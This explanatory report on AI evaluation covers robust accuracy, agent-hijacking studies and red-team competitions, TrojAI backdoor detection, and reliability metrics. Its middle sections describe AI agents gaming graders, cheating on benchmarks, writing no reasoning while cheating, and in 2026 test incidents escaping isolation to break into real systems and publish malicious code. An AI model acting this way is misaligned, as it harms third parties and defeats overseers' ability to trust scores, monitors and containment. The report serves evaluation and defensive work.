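The logs should include the exact model version, the company that hosted it and the version of the test code. The host matters because two companies can run the same model with different context limits, or in a compressed form that saves money but may lower its scores. The network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published ones to catch such problems. This is sensible, but a tester who looks for faults only when a score is lower than the developer's will tend to get scores that agree with the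 developer's.

The network's guide covers only a small part of safety testing. It excludes red-team tests, in which people or programs attack a system to find weaknesses, and automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes tests of agents and of propensity, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. The network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to other guides for the rest. A housing agency testing whether its chatbot would leak a tenant's income would find advice on graders and logs, but none on designing the attack.

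### What critics said about the draft

AI 800-2 was still a draft in July 2026, when the network's guide linked to the January text, and there has been no sign of a final version since. The public comment period closed on 31 March. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can read only those that the commenters released themselves.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues that the draft focuses too much on capability. The researchers want NIST to make reliability an equal objective and to require repeated runs. The draft already lists the number of runs as a setting, but mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also found that mistakes in the answer key can distort some measures more than others. In a customer service test called τ-bench, some agents that were confident and right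 looked overconfident because the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

The National Fair Housing Alliance wrote on behalf of a coalition, which had 18 members according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined it. Its main complaint is that the draft lets testers choose what to measure, so they can follow it carefully and never test for discrimination. It asked NIST to explicitly require discrimination tests for systems used in housing, lending, employment and similar fields, and to pay for benchmarks in those fields. NIST can't require anything through a voluntary guide, but the complaint is fair, because testers can follow every step for running a test well without finding out that they chose the wrong test.

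NIST has not published a reply to either letter. In August 2026 it released another draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. The method could help a housing agency or a lender design a test for discrimination, but NIST did not present it as an answer to the coalition. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

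## Testing security against attackers who adapt

If a chatbot handles 99 out of 100 ordinary questions properly, its users will run into a failure now and then. An attacker will look for a question it fails on and, once he has found one, ask it every time. Testers learn little about how hard that search is from an average score or from a clean run on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, so a security test needs people or programs that actively search for failures.

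### Ordinary and robust accuracy

*Ordinary accuracy* is the share of inputs that a system gets right when nobody tampers with them. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it gets right no matter how an attacker changes them, within stated limits. For a system *f* and *n* inputs *x*ᵢ with correct answers *y*ᵢ:

- ordinary accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]
- robust accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ min 1[*f*(*x*′) = *y*ᵢ], with the minimum over all *x*′ in *S*(*x*ᵢ)

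1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. *S*(*x*ᵢ) is the set of permitted versions of the input, including the original. Because the formula takes the minimum over these versions, an input scores 0 if even one change succeeds.

Suppose a program that reads road signs gets 950 of 1,000 photographs right, so its ordinary accuracy is 95 per cent. The attacker may put one small sticker anywhere on a sign. A tester tries 20 stickers on every sign, one at a time, and the program reads 900 signs correctly every time. Its robust accuracy on these photographs is at most 90 per cent. If another tester designs a sticker that fools the program on 700 of those 900 signs, the limit drops to 20 per cent, although the program hasn't changed.

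A fixed set of attacks can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy because it tests only some of the permitted changes in *S*(*x*ᵢ). Adding attacks can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change succeeds. Researchers can sometimes prove this for tiny changes to an image, but an email to an AI assistant can contain any text.

For an AI agent, the "right" result is usually not doing what the attacker wants. Testers report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that work. If one attack works on 30 per cent of tasks, robust accuracy across the whole set is at most 70 per cent, because other attacks may work on some of the remaining tasks. To get closer to the true figure, testers use *adaptive attacks*, which they design or adjust to beat the specific defence being tested.

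### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
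|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A bank can lock an account after three wrong passwords. Limiting an attacker's attempts is harder when they email the same hidden instruction to 1,000 people who use the same AI assistant, because each person receives it only once.

### CAISI's hijacking study

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes a test of *agent hijacking*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in data that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent receives its user's instructions and the outside data as one input, so it may treat the attacker's text as an order.

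CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank), each with tools that the agent can use. In every scenario, the agent comes across data containing an attack while doing a legitimate job. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks.

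CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on other office tasks that they had held back. The strongest existing attack had worked 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81 per cent. The agent therefore resisted hijacking in 19 per cent of cases at most, although a buyer who saw only the old test might have put the figure at 89 per cent. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had not designed them for those.

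CAISI also examined five malicious tasks separately, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Success rates averaged 57 per cent but varied a lot between tasks. Running a malicious program had a high success rate and could make many other attacks possible. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often but could do enormous damage.

When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked. Some cases were probably very easy for the attacker and others nearly impossible. When cases differ like this, calculating the risk of repeated attacks from the average rate overestimates it, so testers need to repeat the attacks to measure it.

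### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Developers often add a defence to a model and report that it stops nearly every known attack. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Some use extra instructions to keep the model on its task, and some train it on examples of attacks. Others put a separate filter around the model or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

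The researchers used four families of attack. Three are automated. One uses the model's internal mathematics, one trains a second model to attack, and one evolves better attacks from earlier ones. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. All four follow roughly the same cycle of proposing an attack, seeing how well it does and improving it. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

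Attackers' success rates against most of the defences were originally reported as near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Against one model trained to resist hijacking, the success rate was 2 per cent with a fixed set of attacks and 96 per cent with adaptive ones. Against the most resistant filter, adaptive attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared people with the automated search on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of these, and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

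These results are strong evidence against relying on the original tests, but they don't show how hard an attack would be in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Some of the automated attacks also received a filter's confidence score after each try, which a real attacker may not see. The researchers think filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

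The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack can fool an automatic grader without getting past the defence. They write that even with a perfect grader, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### A competition with 464 attackers

A public competition can attract far more attackers than a government institute could hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The agents used office and household tools, wrote software or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

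The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts, and attacked every model successfully at least once. Success rates ran from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low success rate against Opus 4.5, participants made about 12,000 attempts on it and found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in all 37. A developer who wants to know which jobs are safe to give an agent should look at the results for each scenario as well as the rate per attempt.

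Successful attacks also rose roughly in line with attempts, even for the more resistant models. If the participants had been running out of ideas, successes should have slowed relative to attempts. More time would probably have produced more successful attacks, and perhaps more broken scenarios.

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 of these that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score on a fixed test set built from those attacks, even though participants had broken it in about a third of the scenarios.

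CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, says that competitions are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks, and that more capable models were not consistently more secure. The correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models.

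The success rates don't measure the risk in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would rarely know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable with respect to the attacker's information, but a more skilled group with the same information could have succeeded more often. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort was uneven, and a few people found a large share of the successful attacks. Several of the developers helped design the scenarios, although the platform hid the models' names from participants.

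Most of the attacks remain private. CAISI and the UK institute received the full data, while the participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open ones. Sharing the attacks helps developers fix weaknesses, but testers may soon learn little from trying the same attacks on the next version of those models. The organisers plan to hold new competitions, with quarterly updates.

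### TrojAI and hidden triggers

An attacker may also tamper with a model before the buyer receives it. Someone with access to the training data can train a road-sign reader to recognise a stop sign correctly unless it has a yellow square on it. This hidden behaviour is called a *trojan*, and the yellow square is its *trigger*. *Cassandra* (2020), a paper on one method of detecting trojans, describes early sets of road-sign models, half of which had trojans. The trojaned models were about as accurate on ordinary pictures as the clean ones, so an accuracy test would not have separated them.

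Those sets came from TrojAI, which began work in 2020 as a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models did jobs such as classifying images, answering questions and spotting malicious software, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams built detectors that examined a finished model and estimated the chance that it had a trojan.

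In each round, NIST gave the teams some labelled models for practice and kept the rest hidden, so teams couldn't inspect them and solve the problem by hand. Each team uploaded its detector and the necessary software in one file. NIST ran the file on hidden models, on a virtual machine without internet access, and put the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours, so for most rounds NIST kept another "holdout" set to check whether they were tuning their detectors to the hidden models.

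The main measure eventually became the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table shows the best results from three teams using *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from a model to find an input that makes it misbehave.

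| Round | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment in text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Most of these are good scores, although 12 models are too few to show that a detector is nearly perfect. The practice models also usually contained the same general kinds of trojan as the hidden ones, which gave the teams an advantage that a buyer would lack. In later rounds the testers released fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned.

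Detectors did worse on unfamiliar cases. The testers took detectors from three rounds of image classification and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well in its own round and poorly in the other two. Another team's later detectors kept much of their performance on older rounds, so exposure to more kinds of trojan seems to have helped. In the round where the testers checked for overfitting, some detectors did much better on the practice models than on the hidden test models. They did not do noticeably better on the hidden test models than on the holdout set, which suggests that the teams hadn't used repeated submissions to fit their detectors to the test models.

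A clearer warning came from tests on trojans that work only some of the time. For the official language model round, NIST had included a trojaned model only if every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers later tried 12 leftover models with less reliable triggers. Four detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 in the official test, but on these models the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker triggers had made little difference. An unreliable trigger could still be useful to an attacker. If it works 20 per cent of the time and he can use it ten times, he has about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success.

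Reese and colleagues also found accidental triggers in models with no planted trojan. For example, if nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. A detector may report such a shortcut as a trojan. Nobody planted it, so the report counts as a false alarm, but an attacker can still exploit the shortcut.

Removing a trojan was harder still for large language models. TrojAI scored repairs by *fidelity*, which is the fraction of the trigger's success that the repair removed multiplied by the fraction of ordinary performance that the model kept. If a repair reduces a trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One method scored above 0.9 on image models, but the best score for language models on a leaderboard from December 2024 was 0.52. The programme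 found no way to guarantee that a repaired model was clean.

### What fixed attack sets are good for

A fixed set of attacks is still a cheap way to find known weaknesses. If a public attack from two years ago works on a new agent, the developer has found a real problem without hiring anyone to search for it. However, passing the test is only weak evidence that the agent is secure.

Fixed sets also catch *regressions*, faults that appear when someone changes a system that used to work. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the hijacking test that runs on the UK institute's software, has a default attack that a team can rerun after each update. Suppose an agent resists 495 of 500 stored attacks in May and only 430 after an update in June. The attacks are the same, so the update probably caused the drop, and the team can read the new failures to see what went wrong. Dioptra's saved experiments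 could make such a comparison easier to repeat.

The team should add every new attack that works to the stored set, but keep some of them out of training so that the model can't memorise them. Before a major release, the team needs people to attack the new version with full knowledge of its defences. If they fail, the report should include how many attempts they made and how long they spent, since failing after three months is much stronger evidence that the defences work than failing after an afternoon.

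## Systems that cheat on tests, recognise them or escape them

An AI agent with tools may look up the answers to a test, tamper with the marking or break into computers unrelated to the task. Testers then have to work out what the score means. In several cases in 2026, they also had to work out whom to warn.

| Failure | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer during the test | The agent downloads somebody's published solution | Capability looks too high |
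| Grader gaming | The agent disables the check that its repair should pass | Capability looks too high |
| Behaving differently because it suspects a test | The agent leaves a stray password alone because it looks like bait | Usually makes the system look safer than it is, but can do the opposite; capability looks too low if the system holds back |
| Acting outside the test environment | The agent breaks into a real company's server | Capability looks too high if the agent finds the answer there; otherwise the score may not change, but the company can suffer |

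Testers often call such shortcuts cheating, without claiming that the model intends to deceive anyone. The shortcuts inflate scores, which makes a model that follows the rules look weaker than one that breaks them.

### CAISI's search through its old logs

In late 2025 CAISI searched its stored transcripts, the step-by-step records of past tests, for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers implemented it. A model can cheat in this sense without intending to and without having been told the rule. They distinguish grader gaming from *solution contamination*, in which the model finds information that reveals the answer. Unlike contamination through training, this happens during the test, so it can affect even a test written after the model's release.

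The search covered three benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, and the agent solves each one by finding a secret string called a flag. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to repair real software. In CVE-Bench, it has to exploit a known flaw in a program. CAISI uses its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes some private tasks.

There were too many transcripts to read by hand. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three language models reviewed them. Each model received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. It rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5 across the three models. People then checked every case of successful cheating. This removes false alarms but can't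 recover cases the models missed, so the rates below are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the software, with the repair already made | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

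Individual models differed from these averages. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini gamed the grader in five of its 498 tasks (1 per cent), and it found no cases for the other four models. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to send a carefully constructed request to trigger the flaw, but instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding.

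False passes in 4.8 per cent of all runs can also make up a large share of the successes. If agents had passed 20 per cent of the runs, almost a quarter of those passes would have been false.

CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, so the models and the number of attempts varied between benchmarks. The results therefore can't be used to rank models or to estimate how common cheating is in general. In these logs, failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in the data on flag guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, but none ever guessed correctly.

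The testers created some of the loopholes themselves. CAISI had accidentally left one Cybench flag in a configuration file, where agents found it. It also hadn't told the models that they weren't allowed to look up walkthroughs.

### Closing the loopholes

CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cyber tests, agents can install software packages and visit a few approved websites, because a complete ban on internet access would stop legitimate work such as reading a manual. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends making such decisions case by case and giving clearer instructions. The old CVE-Bench prompt limited agents to what the testers had given them. The new one lets them download the target program's source code, as a human researcher would, but says that crashing the server some other way counts as a failure.

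An unenforced rule gives an advantage to models that break it. CAISI therefore suggests that testers discard runs in which a model broke the rules or, if there are many such runs, add a second grader that marks them as failures. Hidden tests also help. If a program should add two numbers and the only visible test is 2 + 3, an agent can pass by always returning 5, but a hidden test of 4 + 7 would catch this.

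Closing one loophole may leave another open. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents built on two small open models to improve machine-learning programs. The researchers first tested their protections against an agent scripted to cheat. It could still read the test answers when they locked only the marking code, and could still change that code when they blocked only access to the answers. Using both protections together stopped both kinds of cheating.

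Without a script, the agents tried to change the marking code in about half of the runs and never tried to read the answers. The study pooled two agent designs, so most of the attempts may have come from one of them. Locking the code prevented successful tampering but increased the typical running time by 25 to 31 per cent.

### The UK study of five models

In July 2026, the UK institute AISI published its own study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which was designed to measure attempts to cheat. It defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut. Five models had to find flags in simulated computer systems, and nobody prompted them to cheat. A language model reviewed their reasoning and actions for cheating. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases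 of cheating that people had found.

The institute ran each model 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The rates appear in its charts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives them as numbers. The margins below assume independent runs, so they may be too narrow.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 95% margin |
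|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | ±3.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | ±3.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | ±2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | ±2.6 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | ±2.4 points |

These percentages are much higher than CAISI's partly because they include failed attempts. For its published capability results, the UK institute also has people read the transcripts. It knows of no model that has cheated successfully without being caught, but how reassuring that is depends on how well the reviewers detect cheating.

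More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that the way developers train a model matters as well as its ability. All three OpenAI models had higher rates than both Anthropic models, which fits that explanation, but five models from two companies are weak evidence for it. However, CAISI's *Background* to its study cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who made tasks that nobody could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most of those cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Impossible tasks may reveal a tendency to cheat that solvable tasks don't.

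When the researchers asked the models about their cheating, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable way to detect cheating either. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none in 87 per cent of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of its cheating cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

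### One model with three time horizons

Testers who catch cheating still have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70 per cent if the tester counts the cheating as success and 50 per cent if it counts as failure. If the tester discards those 20 tasks, the score is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent. None of these scores is clearly right, because the agent might have solved some of the 20 tasks honestly if it had tried.

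The choice made an enormous difference when METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. In some, it used its early submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it recovered hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

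| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. If cheating counts as success, the model seldom fails even on the longest tasks, so the estimate depends on how the model would do on tasks longer than any in the test. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

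The lowest estimate is not necessarily the most accurate. Extracting hidden code takes skill, so someone worried about hacking might reasonably treat it as evidence of capability, though it is weak evidence of whether the model can finish a week's programming. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

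### When a model suspects a test

Looking for hidden test code requires some idea of how a test works. *Evaluation awareness* goes further and means that a system recognises it is probably being tested. METR saw substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a cyber test in which some agents found the test's research paper and code. They concluded that the grader would check how they had found the flag as well as whether it was correct. Most already had the right flag by cheating, but many kept hacking for days to satisfy this extra check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, so the extra work could not have improved their scores.

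Awareness of a test doesn't prove that a model would behave worse outside it. To find that out, testers need to know how often it misbehaves when it suspects a test and how often when it doesn't. If *a* is the share of runs in which it suspects a test, then:

observed rate = *a* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misuses a password in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of the test runs, the tester will report a misuse rate of 1.9 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real jobs, the rate for customers will be 9.1 per cent. But if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicions don't affect the score.

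Testers can sort transcripts by whether the model mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The scenarios that look artificial may also be more likely to prompt misbehaviour. A better experiment changes only the clues that suggest a test, such as an obviously invented company name, and compares the results. Apollo Research has asked NIST to support the development of methods for dealing with evaluation awareness.

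Believing that everything is a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when in fact they could reach real companies. Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real.

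Opus 4.7 also recognised that it had reached a real company in all four of its runs, and carried on. The three models had different tasks and only six runs between them, so these results are weak evidence about which is safest. They do show that a model can't be relied on to stop when it recognises a real target.

A model that stops misbehaving in tests may have become safer or may have learned to avoid detection. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since testers who catch obvious cheating would probably catch worse misconduct too. METR would be more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct.

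### Tests that reached real systems

The agents in the OpenAI test with the imaginary extra check were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. In July 2026, they exploited flaws in shared internal software to get online and exchange messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to their tasks. They obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data, and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

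Difficult tasks were one cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longest did most of the damage. OpenAI had also run the test without the protections it uses for customers. In a later experiment based on the same test, the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and harness could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

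People also missed chances to stop it. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed some of the flaws and let testing resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings.

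After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models didn't have to escape, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access open. One fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website, and in that case the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers.

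Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which helps explain why the problem lasted so long. If such runs had occurred at random, a check of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 96 per cent chance of finding none. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar complains that it went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught it.

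A government platform had the same problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test of seven models in late July. The UK institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters for the test. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

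Nine of those 10 runs were by Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often the model does this. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete without breaking its limits. But the behaviour also occurred in some correctly configured runs, and the institute doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

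### Isolation and monitoring after July

All three organisations tightened their controls. OpenAI built stronger barriers between its test environments, the internet and its other networks. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in every test that involves tools. If a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

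Anthropic halted its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. By 31 August it had resumed external testing with new safeguards, after a pause of several weeks, according to Reuters. Anthropic later said that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has added a test with a deliberately misconfigured task that has no permitted solution, to see whether the model gives up or looks for a solution elsewhere.

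The UK institute will require a specific reason for giving an agent internet access, check that tasks can be solved as intended, and limit in advance what an agent could do if it ignored its instructions. Restricting internet access makes the tests less like a real attack, since real attackers can use the whole internet. The institute is trying to keep some realism by controlling which connections an agent can make.

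It is also introducing monitors that can block an action while the test is running. OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this doesn't show how well the monitor would catch something new. A monitor that reads only reasoning would have had nothing to read in most of Opus 4.7's cheating cases. Unusual network traffic first alerted the UK institute.

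## From test conditions to real use

A score can be precise and free of cheating and still apply only to the conditions of the test. A test has *external validity* if its result also holds in real use. For a chatbot that answers questions about housing grants, at least seven things can change after the test:

| What changes | During the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Testers who write clear questions | Tenants who are upset, in a hurry or writing in a second language |
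| Tools | Search in a fixed set of documents | Access to live tenancy records |
| Safeguards | Filters off, to find out what the model can do | Filters on, perhaps blocking some legitimate questions |
| Surrounding software | The test harness | The agency's website, with different instructions |
| Stakes | Nobody loses anything | A wrong answer can cost a family its grant |
| Time | The grant rules in March | New rules from September |
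| Model version | The version the testers recorded | Whatever version the supplier now provides |

Changes between testing and real use can make a model safer or more dangerous, so there is no standard way to adjust a test score for them. Filters usually make the product safer than the tested version, while access to live records means it could leak real data. AISI, the UK institute, says it tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", which most customers will never encounter, because it wants to know what an attacker could get out of them.

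### Reliability and average accuracy

A buyer might ask whether a result holds when the agent does the same job again before asking whether it holds in new conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for agents running on 15 models. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench with verified answers. The agents did each task five times. They also did the tasks with reworded instructions, with deliberate tool faults and with reformatted data.

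*Consistency* means getting the same result when the same task is repeated. If *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, then:

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

Suppose two agents each average 60 per cent accuracy on ten tasks. The first always succeeds at six tasks and always fails at the other four, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. An agency could give its staff the four tasks that the first agent fails, but it would have to check everything the second agent did. An agent that failed every task every time would also have a consistency of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

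*Robustness* here is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80 per cent of tasks normally and 60 per cent when someone rewords the instructions has a robustness of 0.75.

*Predictability* depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. They calculated 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. For a confidence of 90 per cent, the squared gap is 0.01 if the agent succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

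The researchers also separately measured two components of predictability, calibration and discrimination. An agent that solves 70 per cent of its tasks and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, which means the agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

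Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the average of the three reliability scores improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

| Property | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Still low, with little improvement |
| Robustness to tool faults and changed formats | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
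| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |

On GAIA, the newer agents estimated their overall success rate more accurately than older ones, but they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

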